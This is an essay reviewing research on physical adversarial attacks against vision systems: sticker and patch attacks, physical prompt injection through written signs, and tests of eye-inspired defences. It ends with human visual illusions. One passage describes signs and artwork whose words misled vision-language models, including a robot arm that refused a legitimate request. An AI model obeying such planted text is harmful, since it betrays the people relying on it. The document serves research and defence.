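These attackers knew the internals of their target network. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested attacks without that knowledge. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide signs, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and used two public detectors to design the stickers. They then drove four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years towards the signs at about 8 kilometres an hour, starting from about 50 metres away.

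The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, with three runs of each. The attack worked every time in two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer to unfamiliar networks. Not knowing the target seems to have lowered the success rate far more than the movement of the car did.

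More recent attacks target vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in words. Some developers use these models to plan the actions of cars and robots. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes printed patches that attack such driving systems. It uses expectation over transformation to allow for rotation, shifts and changes in brightness, and tests the patches in 10 real scenes. It reports higher success rates than earlier methods.

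Because these models can read, an attacker can also mislead them with written words. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for misleading instructions to put on signs. They tested the signs on systems for landing drones, driving cars and tracking objects from the air, as well as on a real robotic vehicle, and report that the signs consistently outperformed the best earlier attacks. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The robot refused a legitimate request when an artwork containing the words "stop look around" stood nearby. In another test, it ignored a handwritten warning that the paint on a toy was still wet. This kind of attack is called physical prompt injection, as in the titles of *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Physical Prompt Injection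 against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026).

| Attack | What varied between views | Size | Success | Visibility to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face, edited file (Sharif and colleagues) | Nothing | Average of 1.7 per pixel | 100% | Probably none |
| Printed photographs, fast attack (Kurakin and colleagues) | Phone held roughly straight on | Epsilon of 16 | 64% mislabelled, against 20% of unaltered prints | Slight noise at most |
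| Spectacle frames (Sharif and colleagues) | Small changes of pose | 6–10% of the picture | 80–100% for avoiding recognition, 16–100% for impersonation | Visible, as spectacles |
| Toaster sticker (Brown and colleagues) | Position, size, rotation, background | Various shares of the picture | Rises with size | Obvious |
| Stop-sign poster (Eykholt and colleagues) | 1.5–12 m, up to 60° | Subtle change to the whole sign | 100% | Visible but faint |
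| Stop-sign art stickers (Eykholt and colleagues) | 1.5–12 m, up to 60° | Part of the sign | 80–100% standing, 85–88% driving | Obvious, like graffiti |
| Stickers against production cars (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*) | Approach from about 50 m | Part of the sign | 2 of 30 combinations | Obvious |
| Printed patches (*PhysPatch*) | Rotation, shifts, brightness | Part of the scene | Higher than earlier patches | Visible |
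| Misleading signs (Burbano and colleagues) | Several drone and vehicle tasks | A few words | Higher than earlier attacks | Readable |
| Words on an artwork (*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*) | One robot-arm scene | Three words | One demonstration | Readable |

The last column is mostly guesswork. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that only a study with human participants could show whether people notice their frames, and left that study for later. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers like graffiti because people expect graffiti and ignore it. The stickers are still visible, but the disguise hides the attacker's intention.

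Some attackers stay unnoticed by exploiting the camera instead. In *Invisible Mask* (2018), the attacker lights a face with infrared light, which cameras register but people can't see. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the attacker puts a pattern of dots on the lens, so the pattern stays in the same place in the image however the camera moves. Infrared light doesn't work against human vision. A pattern on a person's spectacles would be more like the lens sticker, but the eyes would still move behind it.

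### Why the sizes are not on one scale

Epsilon measures only how much each pixel value can change, while covered area measures only how much of the picture changes. For example, an attack on a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels could change every value by 16, or it could change 6.5 per cent of them, about the area of a pair of spectacle frames, by 100.

| Measure | Every value changed by 16 | 6.5% of values changed by 100 |
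|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 16 | 100 |
| Share of values changed | 100% | 6.5% |
| Average change over the whole picture | 16 | 6.5 |
| Root of the summed squares (black 0, white 1) | 24 | 39 |

The frames are about six times as large by epsilon and 1.6 times as large by the root of the summed squares, but less than half as large by average change. None of these measures shows whether people would notice the change. A colour-space distance, like the one Athalye and colleagues used for the turtle, comes closer because it gives more weight to colour differences that people easily see. But it still doesn't distinguish a change that forms a face from one that forms a random blotch.

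When a camera's distance from a sign doubles, a sticker on the sign covers a quarter as much of the picture but the same share of the sign. Brown and colleagues measure their sticker as a share of the whole picture, so by their measure the attack shrinks as the viewer steps back. If the picture is cropped so that the sign fills the classifier's input, stepping back removes detail but doesn't change the sticker's share of the input.

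The eightfold increase for printed photographs is therefore one of the few real answers to how much larger a physical attack has to be. It applies to an attacker who didn't account for the camera, and one who did could presumably succeed with a smaller increase.

### Attacks that must last for many frames

Most of these success rates are for single images, but a car acts on video. *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) describes how driving systems commonly use a detector to find the objects in each frame and a tracking program to predict where each object will appear next. The tracker combines its prediction with the new detection, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. If the detector misses an object, the tracker keeps it for a set number of frames before dropping it, so hiding a pedestrian for one or two frames does not make the system lose track of them.

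Li and Velipasalar conclude that tracking makes an attack harder but that a strong one can still succeed. Their evidence is thin, because the conclusion leans on an earlier study and their introduction still has "x%" where some of the error rates should be. A simple calculation shows why the conclusion is plausible. If an attack hides the object in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the average number of frames before it succeeds R times in a row is

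(1 − pᴿ) / ((1 − p)pᴿ).

Suppose the program drops an object after missing it in 30 frames in a row, or one second of video. An attack that works in 99 per cent of frames takes about 35 frames on average to make the program drop the object. At 90 per cent it takes 226 frames, or 7.5 seconds, and at 80 per cent it takes more than two minutes. A car travelling at 32 kilometres an hour covers the last 76 metres to a sign in about 8.5 seconds. Tracking would therefore stop many moderately good attacks but barely delay one that works in 99 per cent of frames.

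The longer memory in commercial sign recognition is a bigger obstacle. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports experiments in which researchers showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. If a single detection were enough to store a sign, an attack with a 99 per cent chance of hiding it in each of 250 independent frames would succeed only 8 per cent of the time, while an attack with just a 1 per cent chance of making a false sign appear in each frame would succeed 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers allowed for this memory, some hiding attacks that had appeared to succeed 50 to 90 per cent of the time succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time or less.

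They suggest that memory is a major reason why the attacks failed on production cars, but their own results fit this poorly. The one car without such a memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car that the stickers fooled had one. A better explanation seems to be that the stickers did not transfer to an unfamiliar network.

### Closer to fooling people, or only a disguise?

Elsayed and colleagues noticed that attacks designed to work from many views or on many networks sometimes have features that people find meaningful. The toaster sticker has features that look like parts of a toaster, and a cat picture that Athalye altered to pass as a computer from many views has features that look like parts of a computer. Elsayed and colleagues took this as a clue that such attacks might transfer to people. If they are right, designing an attack on a network to withstand movement also makes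 it more likely to fool people.

A sceptic would say that the attacker is now just drawing pictures of toasters. A photograph of a toaster also makes people think of a toaster from almost any angle, and nobody would call it an adversarial example.

As a control, Brown and colleagues inserted a picture of a real toaster into the same kinds of scenes, and it worked far less well than the sticker. The sticker's effect on networks therefore doesn't come only from depicting a toaster. They argue that a network that must give one label to a scene with several objects learns to pick the most prominent one, and that the sticker is more prominent to the network than any real object. People would presumably find the picture of the real toaster much more like a toaster. The sticker may look slightly more like something people recognise, but most of its effect on the network comes from features that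 people don't respond to.

Attacks don't have to resemble their target to survive different views. The art stickers on the stop sign don't look like a "45", and the spectacle frames used to impersonate Milla Jovovich have little room to show her face. Brown and colleagues disguised their toaster sticker as a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, and it remained fairly effective. Attacks may resemble their target mainly when the task is hard. The toaster sticker had to work on five networks with 1,000 labels each and against any background, whereas the frames had to fool one network trained to recognize ten people.

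Written instructions come closest to being something that people and machines both understand. Anyone who can read would see the same words on the artwork as the robot did, but would know that they weren't an order.

Deciding between the two readings is harder when an attack also fools people. For most of the attacks in the table, people presumably still give the original label and only the network changes its answer. But if everyone who studies an altered photograph of a cat for as long as they like says "toaster", the sceptic is right almost by definition, because a completely successful attack turns the picture into a picture of something else.

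Solid objects avoid this problem, as the painted disc did. A man in a perfect mask of Milla Jovovich is still not her, even if everybody is convinced, and a paper toaster is still not a toaster. People fooled by these disguises have made a mistake. Calling them disguises means only that the change wasn't small. A road sign falls between the two cases. If someone covers a stop sign with a convincing speed limit sign, drivers read the new sign correctly but are still wrong about the rule at that junction.

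A fairer test would compare the attack with an ordinary picture of the target at the same size. Gaziv and colleagues made a similar comparison in people by blending in photographs of the target animal. For the toaster sticker, researchers could place it, a photograph of a toaster and the tie-dye version in the same real scenes, and ask people what they saw. If more people reported a real toaster with the sticker than with the photograph, the sticker would have come closer to fooling them in a way a simple disguise doesn't. If the photograph was more effective, as seems likely, the sticker would resemble a toaster little more than a crude drawing does. Letting people walk around the table would make it harder for either to pass as a real toaster, since both are flat.

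## Whether eye-like sampling makes networks robust

Almost all the networks described so far receive the whole picture at once, at uniform sharpness. The crops that Luo and colleagues used were an early exception. Since then, several groups have built networks that sample a picture through more than one fixation, each sharp at the centre and coarse around it. If this kind of sampling helps protect people, it should also help protect a network, and researchers can test a network much more severely than a person.

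The severity of a test depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has to transfer a perturbation from another network or estimate the gradients from many queries. In an adaptive attack, the attacker takes the defence into account, for example by planning for the fixations. When attackers have used all these methods on eye-like networks, the sampling has protected the networks only against very small perturbations.

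### A sharp centre and several fixations

Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, 2020) resampled each picture around a fixation point, taking many pixels near the point and few far from it. The result looks like a photograph with an enlarged centre and squeezed edges. The network processed the picture from five fixed points, the four corners and the middle, and averaged its scores. Another version imitated the range of scales in the visual cortex by cutting four squares around each point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, and resizing them all to 40 pixels.

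The researchers attacked these networks in many small steps and computed the gradients through the whole process, including the resampling. Most of their tests used ten kinds of object. For perturbations with an epsilon of up to about 5, the eye-like networks were up to 30 percentage points more accurate than the best ordinary network, though in some tests they were no better. The advantage disappeared for larger perturbations. On one set of small pictures, every network without adversarial training had an accuracy of about zero at an epsilon of 13.

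An attack can also fail because it follows misleading gradients, so Vuyyuru and colleagues checked for signs of this. Perturbations of unlimited size reduced accuracy to zero, as they should, since they can turn any image into any other. Multi-step attacks did at least as well as single-step ones, and gradient-based attacks did better than gradient-free ones. Using up to 1,000 steps instead of 5 made little difference.

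The network with uneven sampling was more robust than a comparison network that only cropped the picture at five points, so looking from several places does not explain the benefit. Luo and colleagues likewise found that crops gave no protection against an attacker who knew the crops in advance. Vuyyuru and colleagues suggest that uneven sampling makes a network learn larger features, which would help even if the network never moved its fixation.

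*SAFER-AiD* (Liu, Ts'o and colleagues, 2025), however, later reported zero accuracy for this design at an epsilon of 1, under an attack that adjusts its own step size. This test used 1,000 kinds of object, which gives an attacker many more wrong answers to choose from, so it may not contradict the earlier result.

Kiritani and Ono (2020), in *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping Is Robust Against Adversarial Attacks*, used a different kind of uneven sampling. If the fixation is at (x₀, y₀), their program places each point (x, y) of the picture at

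ρ = ln √[(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²], θ = the angle from the fixation to the point.

A narrow ring near the fixation gets as many samples as a wide ring farther out. Enlarging the picture around the fixation adds the same amount to every ρ, and rotating it adds the same amount to every θ, so both changes become shifts, which networks handle well. The network takes ten glimpses and learns where to sample next, with some random scatter around each chosen point.

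The results hardly support the title. At an epsilon of 2, a gradient attack fooled the network on 436 of the 498 pictures it had recognised at a standard size of 224 by 224 pixels, and on 269 of 559 at their original size. An attack that estimated gradients from queries succeeded less often, at 35 and 10 per cent respectively. Kiritani and Ono do not describe averaging the gradients over the random scatter, and an attack that did so might have succeeded more often.

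### An attacker who plans for the fixations

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the best test of an eye-like network in *Human Eyes–Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks Are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises*. One part of their network samples the whole picture coarsely and sets the next fixation point. Another takes a retina-like sample around that point and combines information over 12 fixations. They compared this network with ones that cropped one square at each fixation, or two squares at different resolutions, and with an ordinary network that did neither.

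They added random scatter to the fixations, as a real eye would, and used expectation over transformation so that the attack accounted for it. Each of the attack's 100 steps used gradients averaged over 40 random samples, and the attack targeted all 12 glances together. The table shows the attack's success rate in per cent, with epsilon converted to the 0 to 255 scale.

| Network | Any wrong label, epsilon 0.5 | Any wrong label, epsilon 1.8 | Chosen wrong label, epsilon 0.8 | Chosen wrong label, epsilon 2.6 |
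|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina-like samples | 28.2 | 78.8 | 4.7 | 55.2 |
| Two crops | 49.2 | 96.1 | 22.4 | 96.1 |
| One crop | 65.1 | 97.8 | 31.2 | 95.9 |
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 99.8 | 82.8 | 99.8 |

The retina-like network was clearly harder to fool, even when the attacker accounted for its fixations. But the perturbations were tiny, and at an epsilon of 1.8 the attack still succeeded almost 80% of the time.

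These figures give a rough measure of the protection. Attacks with an epsilon of 0.5 fooled the ordinary network 91.5 per cent of the time, and attacks with an epsilon 3.5 times as large fooled the retina-like network less often than that. An equally successful attack on the retina-like network therefore needs an epsilon more than 3.5 times as large. For the network with one crop, the epsilon had to be about 2.5 times as large. The second view predicts such increases, although part of the increase may come from the blurred surround rather than the changes of fixation.

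Another experiment shows why changing the fixation helped. Choi and colleagues designed a perturbation for one fixation, then moved the network's fixation to each point on a 32 by 32 grid. The attack worked mainly near the fixation it was designed for, and the affected area was smallest for the retina-like network. When they designed an attack for two fixations, the affected area around the first shrank in that network but not in the networks that cropped. In the terms of the earlier toy calculation, the two views had a low r, so the attacker had to divide a limited perturbation between them.

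Their explanation is that moving a crop only shifts the perturbation across the network's input, and this kind of network responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. Moving a retina-like sample also stretches some parts of the perturbation and squeezes others. In human vision, the same kind of distortion affects whatever the eye has just stopped looking at.

The retina-like network was also the only one that became harder to fool as it took more glances. However, Choi and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that fixations chosen by the network did not protect it significantly better than random or preset ones. This may not hold for other pictures, because the objects in these were so large that almost any fixation landed on one. Varying the fixations did help, since the network became less robust without a rule that discouraged it from looking at the same place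 again.

### Attackers who do not know about the fixations

The largest claims come from black-box tests. Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, tested two existing networks that were not designed as defences. GFNet first processes a shrunken copy of the whole picture, then up to three small patches in detail. FALcon starts from a grid of points, expands a box around any point that seems to lie on an object, and labels the contents of the box with the highest confidence.

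GFNet and FALcon were reportedly up to two or three times as accurate as an ordinary network against perturbations designed on other networks, with an epsilon of 8. In one test on 50,000 photographs, the ordinary network was right 31.5 per cent of the time, FALcon 49.8 per cent and GFNet 57.8 per cent.

Part of this advantage comes from lower resolution rather than fixations. GFNet works with pictures 96 pixels wide, and shrinking a picture from 224 pixels blurs any fine perturbation. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by shrinking the attacked pictures before giving them to the ordinary network. They also designed the attack on pictures that were already small. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

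| Pictures | Ordinary network | GFNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, shrunk to 96 pixels | 52.4 | 75.9 |
| Attacked at full size, then shrunk | 46.0 | 57.8 |
| Shrunk, then attacked | 13.2 | 34.4 |

Shrinking the attacked pictures raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 31.5 to 46.0 per cent, closing more than half of its gap with GFNet, even though it had not been trained on small pictures. When the attack accounted for the shrinking, GFNet's accuracy fell to 34.4 per cent. GFNet was still well ahead of the ordinary network, but the attack did not account for which patches GFNet would examine or how it combined them.

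FALcon shows how an observer might use a good fixation that an attack had missed. In Mukherjee and colleagues' illustrated examples, some starting points on an attacked picture still led to the right label, while others led to a wrong one. FALcon must choose between them by confidence, so an attacker who could make it very confident in a wrong label for one box wouldn't need to affect the other boxes. The researchers leave white-box attacks on both networks for later work.

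SAFER-AiD, by Liu and colleagues, adds a step that imitates how the brain fills in the blind spot. It divides a picture into 16 squares, keeps every pixel in one square and about 6 per cent of the pixels in the others, and repeats this for three fixations. A separate network reconstructs the picture from these samples and passes it to an ordinary classifier. Since most of the perturbed pixels are missing, the network has to rely on what it has learned about ordinary pictures.

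SAFER-AiD raised average accuracy by about 10 to 22 percentage points against attacks transferred from other networks with an epsilon of 16. Learned fixations beat random ones by about 3 to 4 points. This differs from what Choi and colleagues found, perhaps because each glimpse matters more when a system takes only three.

The paper also reports a white-box test at an epsilon of 4, in which SAFER-AiD scored 40.4 per cent and an adversarially trained network scored 30.8 per cent. But the attacker computed gradients for five fixed fixations and skipped the part that chooses where to look, because that part provides no gradients. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a fair test of the fixation policy. They also say that the lack of gradients inherently defends the system against gradient attacks, but this is a poor reason for confidence, because an attacker who builds a smooth substitute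 for the skipped part may still find a weakness.

### A defence inspired by the trembling eye

The history of one defence shows how misleading such a test can be. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a network to imitate the small eye movements that they think make human vision more robust. It copies each picture at four resolutions, from 32 pixels wide down to 4, then shifts each copy at random by up to 3 pixels, adds noise, and slightly changes the contrast and colour. It processes all four copies together, as if several moments of vision had arrived at once.

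They also took advantage of a pattern they found inside networks. When an attack makes the last layer label a dog as a car, the middle layers often still respond as if to a dog. They therefore had many layers give their own scores for every label, and combined the scores with a rule called CrossMax:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that no layer can win by being overconfident.
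2. For each label, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each label, take the third-highest of the remaining scores.

To defeat this rule, an attacker has to make several layers give the wrong answer at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it with the version of AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, meant for networks that use randomness. At an epsilon of 8, a group of three such networks correctly classified about 72 per cent of attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the group scored 48 per cent, about 5 percentage points better than the best published defence. The multi-resolution input alone gave 41 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 25 per cent on CIFAR-100.

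Their second reason for confidence was that when they attacked the network without limiting the perturbation, the results looked like the target to a person. They proposed that a network whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also resist attack.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that most of this robustness was not real. They trained one network with the published code and tested it with increasingly careful attacks, always with an epsilon of 8. The table gives its percentage accuracy on 100 pictures from each set.

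| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Simple gradient attack, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Designed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Also averaged over the random changes | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More averaging, more steps and another measure of error | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The fair comparison is a fall from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100. The 72 per cent figure is for the larger group of networks, which Zhang and colleagues could not test because it had not been released. They also did not test the versions with added adversarial training, for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan claim 78 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 51 per cent on CIFAR-100.

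In the first version of their re-evaluation, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported attacks with perturbations up to ten times the permitted size, because of a programming error that Fort found. The corrected version adds results from Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had attacked the defence separately. The two teams' attacks left the defence with similar accuracy.

### Why the first tests misled

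Zhang and colleagues plotted how the network's error changed as they altered a picture by increasing amounts. The resulting surface was covered in spikes, which send attacks that follow the local slope in the wrong direction. When they froze the random shifts and noise, the surface became much smoother. Averaging over many random shifts and noise samples also revealed the overall slope, though small spikes remained.

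CrossMax caused a separate problem. Only a few of the layers' scores affect the result at any moment, and when an attack changes one of them, another may take its place. This hindered the attack, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan had intended, but it did not remove the weakness. Perturbations designed on a copy that averaged the layers instead also fooled the original.

A further check could have revealed the problem in advance. Zhang and colleagues altered the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and then ran the original attack. It found only 60 per cent of these examples, so its failure to find them in a network can't show that the network has few.

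The resemblance between perturbations and their targets was also weak evidence of robustness. Robust networks often produce perturbations that make sense to people, but so did this network and an earlier defence called ME-Net, and both had low robustness.

Averaging over eye movements was only part of what defeated the defence. Bypassing CrossMax lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points on CIFAR-10, while the first round of averaging lowered it by only another 5. The later improvements included up to 100 random samples per step, but the researchers did not separate their effects. Still, an attack that accounted for both the jitter and the multiple resolutions left little of whatever protection they had given.

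### Randomness can be averaged away

The fixation scatter in the eye-like networks is one of many defences that change the input at random before the network processes it. In a typical assessment, *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) cites work in which such defences held up against attackers with little or partial knowledge of the network but failed in white-box tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that randomness makes a defence notoriously hard to evaluate and rarely helps unless there is a principled reason for it.

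The attacker can again respond with expectation over transformation, averaging the gradient over H random views at each step. The random part of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√H, while the part common to all views stays the same. Suppose that, for one pixel, the common part is 1 and the random part has a standard deviation of 5. A single view then gives the right direction 58 per cent of the time. Averaging 40 views raises this to 90 per cent, and averaging 100 raises it to 98 per cent.

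*Stochastic Security* (2020) notes that researchers typically use only about 10 to 30 samples, and argues that a fair test needs enough to estimate the network's average answer accurately. Zhang and colleagues found that using more than 100 samples did not consistently improve the second attack on the trembling-eye defence. The 40 samples that Choi and colleagues used may therefore have been too few, and their network may be easier to fool than it appears.

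Attacks on randomized networks don't always need averaging. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), an ordinary gradient attack worked well on a group of networks that took turns at random, because networks with the same design and ordinary training shared the same weaknesses. A more varied group could mislead that attack.

### Recognising the object but not the perturbation

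Random views again pose a dilemma for the defender, because a network that copes well with changes of view may be easier to attack in all of them. In the extreme case, the network gives the same answer to any picture before and after the change, including attacked ones, so changing the view provides no protection.

The toy calculation from the second view makes this more precise. Suppose the network's weights in view T are

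w_T = s + u_T,

where s is the same in every view and u_T varies, averages out to zero and is at right angles to s. An attacker who has to succeed in very many views can only use s. Compared with an attack on one known view, the perturbation must be larger by a factor of

√(|s|² + |u|²) / |s| = 1/√r,

where |u| is the typical length of u_T. If u is √3 times as long as s, r is 0.25 and the attack has to be twice as large. If training on many views shrinks u to a third of the length of s, the factor is only 1.05.

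But training can give an object the same score in every view without shrinking u, as long as it makes u_T·x close to zero when x is an ordinary picture. A picture with 155,000 numbers can contain many patterns that never occur in photographs, and u_T could respond strongly to those. The network would then be invariant for objects but not for perturbations, as Luo and colleagues hoped, and the dilemma would largely disappear.

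The protection would still be limited, because s can't be zero and an attacker can always exploit s. In this respect, even the ideal case supports the second view more than the first.

The evidence on which case applies to real networks is mixed. The shared weaknesses reported in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* suggest that networks trained in the same way have a high r. The small vulnerable areas that Choi and colleagues mapped suggest that r is lower when the samples differ in shape. The brain might be closer to the second case, since it processes the centre of vision differently from the surround, but nobody knows how to measure r in a person.

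### Agents that choose their next view

In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a system to counter adversarial patches, such as a printed pattern on a face, by moving a camera through a three-dimensional scene. Moving the camera can reveal what is behind an object, which shifting fixation across a photograph can't do. One part of the system estimates what the scene contains and updates that estimate with every new view. Another part uses the estimate to choose the camera's next position. They tested the system on face recognition and object detection.

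In their theoretical account, the ideal system picks the move that reduces its uncertainty most. If b is its current estimate, o the next view and y the correct answer, it maximises

H(y | b) − H(y | b, o),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They show that, with unlimited data and an unlimited model, their training method leads to this behaviour. It is greedy, since it considers only the next step and not the best path overall.

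Wu and colleagues report that the system cut the average success rate of attacks by 95 per cent, within a few steps and without losing accuracy on ordinary scenes. The figure covers attacks that were not used in training. They trained the system on a wide range of stand-in patches instead of patches from any particular attack, so it probably didn't just memorise one kind of patch.

However, an attack can be unfamiliar to the system without being adaptive. An adaptive attacker would study how the system moves and design a patch for the views it tends to choose, so the 95 per cent doesn't measure success against such an attacker. The training method might even help the attacker. The researchers trained the system with a simplified model of how the view changes when the camera moves, which let them compute gradients. An attacker with the same model could compute gradients for the patch.

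The attacker could also target the system's uncertainty estimate. If the system assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two possible answers, its uncertainty is 0.97 bits, and a good view could remove most of that. If a patch makes it assign 99 per cent probability to the wrong answer, its uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so it will estimate that moving would provide almost no information. Wu and colleagues argue that patches cause unusually high uncertainty, which would prompt the system to check. That may be true of existing patches, but an attacker who knew that high uncertainty triggered a check would try to make a patch that kept uncertainty low.

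A person with no reason to walk around the painted disc has the same problem. The camera's one advantage is that it can take a few extra steps every time, even when nothing seems wrong.

### What the failures say about people

These results undermine a common argument for the movement view. The argument is that people's eyes jump and tremble, networks with similar sampling score better under attack, and so eye movements protect people. The better scores are unreliable evidence, because a network can score better when the sampling blurs the perturbation or hides the gradient, or when the attacker didn't know about the defence.

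But a network's failure doesn't prove that eye movements are useless to people. The trembling-eye defence processed pictures 32 pixels wide and combined its copies in a single pass. A person sees far more detail and makes separate fixations, each of which can affect where the next one lands. White-box attacks also require knowledge of a system's inner workings that nobody has for a brain.

For this reason, the black-box results are in some ways more relevant to people, although engineers rightly distrust them as evidence of security. A black-box attacker can still plan ahead, and allowing for the smaller picture size alone lowered GFNet's accuracy by 23 percentage points.

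Comparing eye-like networks with people under transfer attacks favours the third view. GFNet, which uses several fixations, lost about 18 percentage points of accuracy at an epsilon of 8. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, people had almost no chance to move their eyes, yet much larger perturbations from a standard network had almost no effect on them. The comparison is uneven, since GFNet has much more in common with the networks used to design the attack than a brain does.

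Results from adversarial training also suggest that what a network has learned to respond to matters more for robustness than how it samples the picture. Mukherjee and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with no fixations. It lost less than one percentage point of accuracy under the same attack, although it was right on only 47.9 per cent of unaltered pictures. Vuyyuru and colleagues and Choi and colleagues also found that adversarial training protected a network better than eye-like sampling did.

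Successful attacks on networks would become more worrying as the networks come closer to human vision. Vuyyuru and colleagues point out that if a model of primate vision were accurate enough, its weaknesses could suggest ways to fool people with images that change over time.

None of these studies isolates the effect of movement under a strong attack. To do that, researchers could give one retina-like network 12 samples from a single fixation and then 12 from different fixations, and design an attack for each case using several hundred random samples per step. The amount of processing would be the same, so any difference in the size of perturbation needed to fool the network would be due to the changes of fixation. Choi and colleagues came closest when they tested their network without the rule against looking twice at the same place, but they give no figures for that test.

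## Real objects that deceive observers who move

Some solid objects and printed figures deceive people who are free to move. These examples show whether a fixed design can keep causing an error while the view changes, although their makers weren't attacking human vision the way researchers attack networks. Some of the deceptions fail as soon as the viewer leaves a particular spot. Others persist as the viewer walks about but weaken when the viewer comes close with both eyes open. At least one depends on eye movements and fades as those movements become less frequent.

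### Rooms and pictures that work from one spot

An Ames room is a lopsided room that looks rectangular through a peephole. When two people of equal height stand in its far corners, one looks much taller than the other.

Myrov, Gorina and colleagues, in *Understanding the geometrical properties of an Ames room*, worked out the exact shape of Ames's original. It imitates a cube 108 centimetres on each side, with the peephole in the middle of one wall. To get from the cube to the Ames room, take each point V on the far wall and slide it along the line of sight to

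V′ = s(X)·V, where s(X) = d / (d + X tan θ).

Here X is the point's distance to the right of the peephole, d is the depth of the cube, and θ is the slant of the new far wall, 33.7 degrees. At the left edge s is 1.5 and at the right edge it is 0.75, so the far left corner is twice as far away as the far right one. Sliding a point along a line of sight doesn't change its place in the image, so an eye at the peephole receives the same image from both rooms.

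The match fails from any other position. In a room of this size, moving the eye 6.5 centimetres to the right, about the distance between a person's two eyes, shifts the far right corner by 3.8 degrees and the far left corner by 1.8. In the real cube, both would shift by about 2.7 or 2.8 degrees. A short sideways movement or a second eye provides this evidence, so builders fit a peephole, which *The Nature of Illusions* notes holds the visitor to one eye and one position. A real room can't adjust to a visitor who walks about, but Glennerster, Gilson and colleagues managed something similar in virtual reality in *Perception of size in a 'dynamic Ames room'*.

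In *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, Brian Rogers (2022) argues that the Ames room isn't an illusion, because the light at the peephole is the same as the light from a normal room. *The Nature of Illusions* replies that visitors can verify the distortion, for example by asking two people inside to change places. Both points seem right, but Rogers's is more relevant here. Apart from the odd sizes of the people inside, a visitor at the peephole has no visual evidence of the room's true shape, so mistaking it for a normal room doesn't reveal much of a weakness in human vision.

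It is less clear whether seeing through the illusion once protects people afterwards. According to Myrov and colleagues, the psychologist James Gibson held that the illusion diminishes once people have seen the room with both eyes from several positions, while William Ittelson reported that it returns when they go back to using one eye. If Ittelson is right, knowing the room's true shape does not stop people from misperceiving it again. Myrov and colleagues suggest that Gibson may have used a room of a different shape, which could have given viewers clues to the distortion. Some so-called Ames rooms have floors and ceilings that aren't flat, and the researchers describe one that can't match a rectangular room even from the peephole.

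Stretched pictures, known as anamorphic pictures, have the same limitation. Suppose a pavement artist wants to paint a post that seems to stand upright, 1 metre tall and 3 metres away, for a viewer whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground. The line of sight to the top of the imaginary post reaches the ground at

3 × 1.6 / (1.6 − 1) = 8 metres,

so the artist has to paint a post 5 metres long. If the viewer takes a 1-metre step to the right, the top and base of a real post stay in line. The base of the painted post is now 18 degrees to the viewer's left and its top only 7 degrees. A viewer who still took it for a standing post would see it lean by about 32 degrees.

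Papathomas and Hughes (2019) point out in *Hughes's Reverspectives* that an ordinary painting in perspective still gives a vivid sense of depth from positions other than the one the painter used, despite the geometric distortions. Few people mistake a framed painting for a real street, though. An anamorphic picture can make people think an object is really there, but only from about the right spot.

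### Hollow objects that look solid

The inside of a face mask usually looks like an ordinary face with the nose sticking out. According to *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?*, the illusion persists even when people know the mask's true shape and look with both eyes. In an experiment the paper describes, people viewing virtual hollow faces always judged the nose to be nearer than the cheeks.

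The English artist Patrick Hughes makes painted reliefs that reverse depth in a similar way. He paints a receding scene, such as a street, on pyramids or wedges that stick out from the wall, with the far end of the street on the part nearest the viewer. From a few metres away, people see the street recede. Papathomas and Hughes note that, unlike the Ames room, the reliefs work from a wide range of positions and distances, even with both eyes open.

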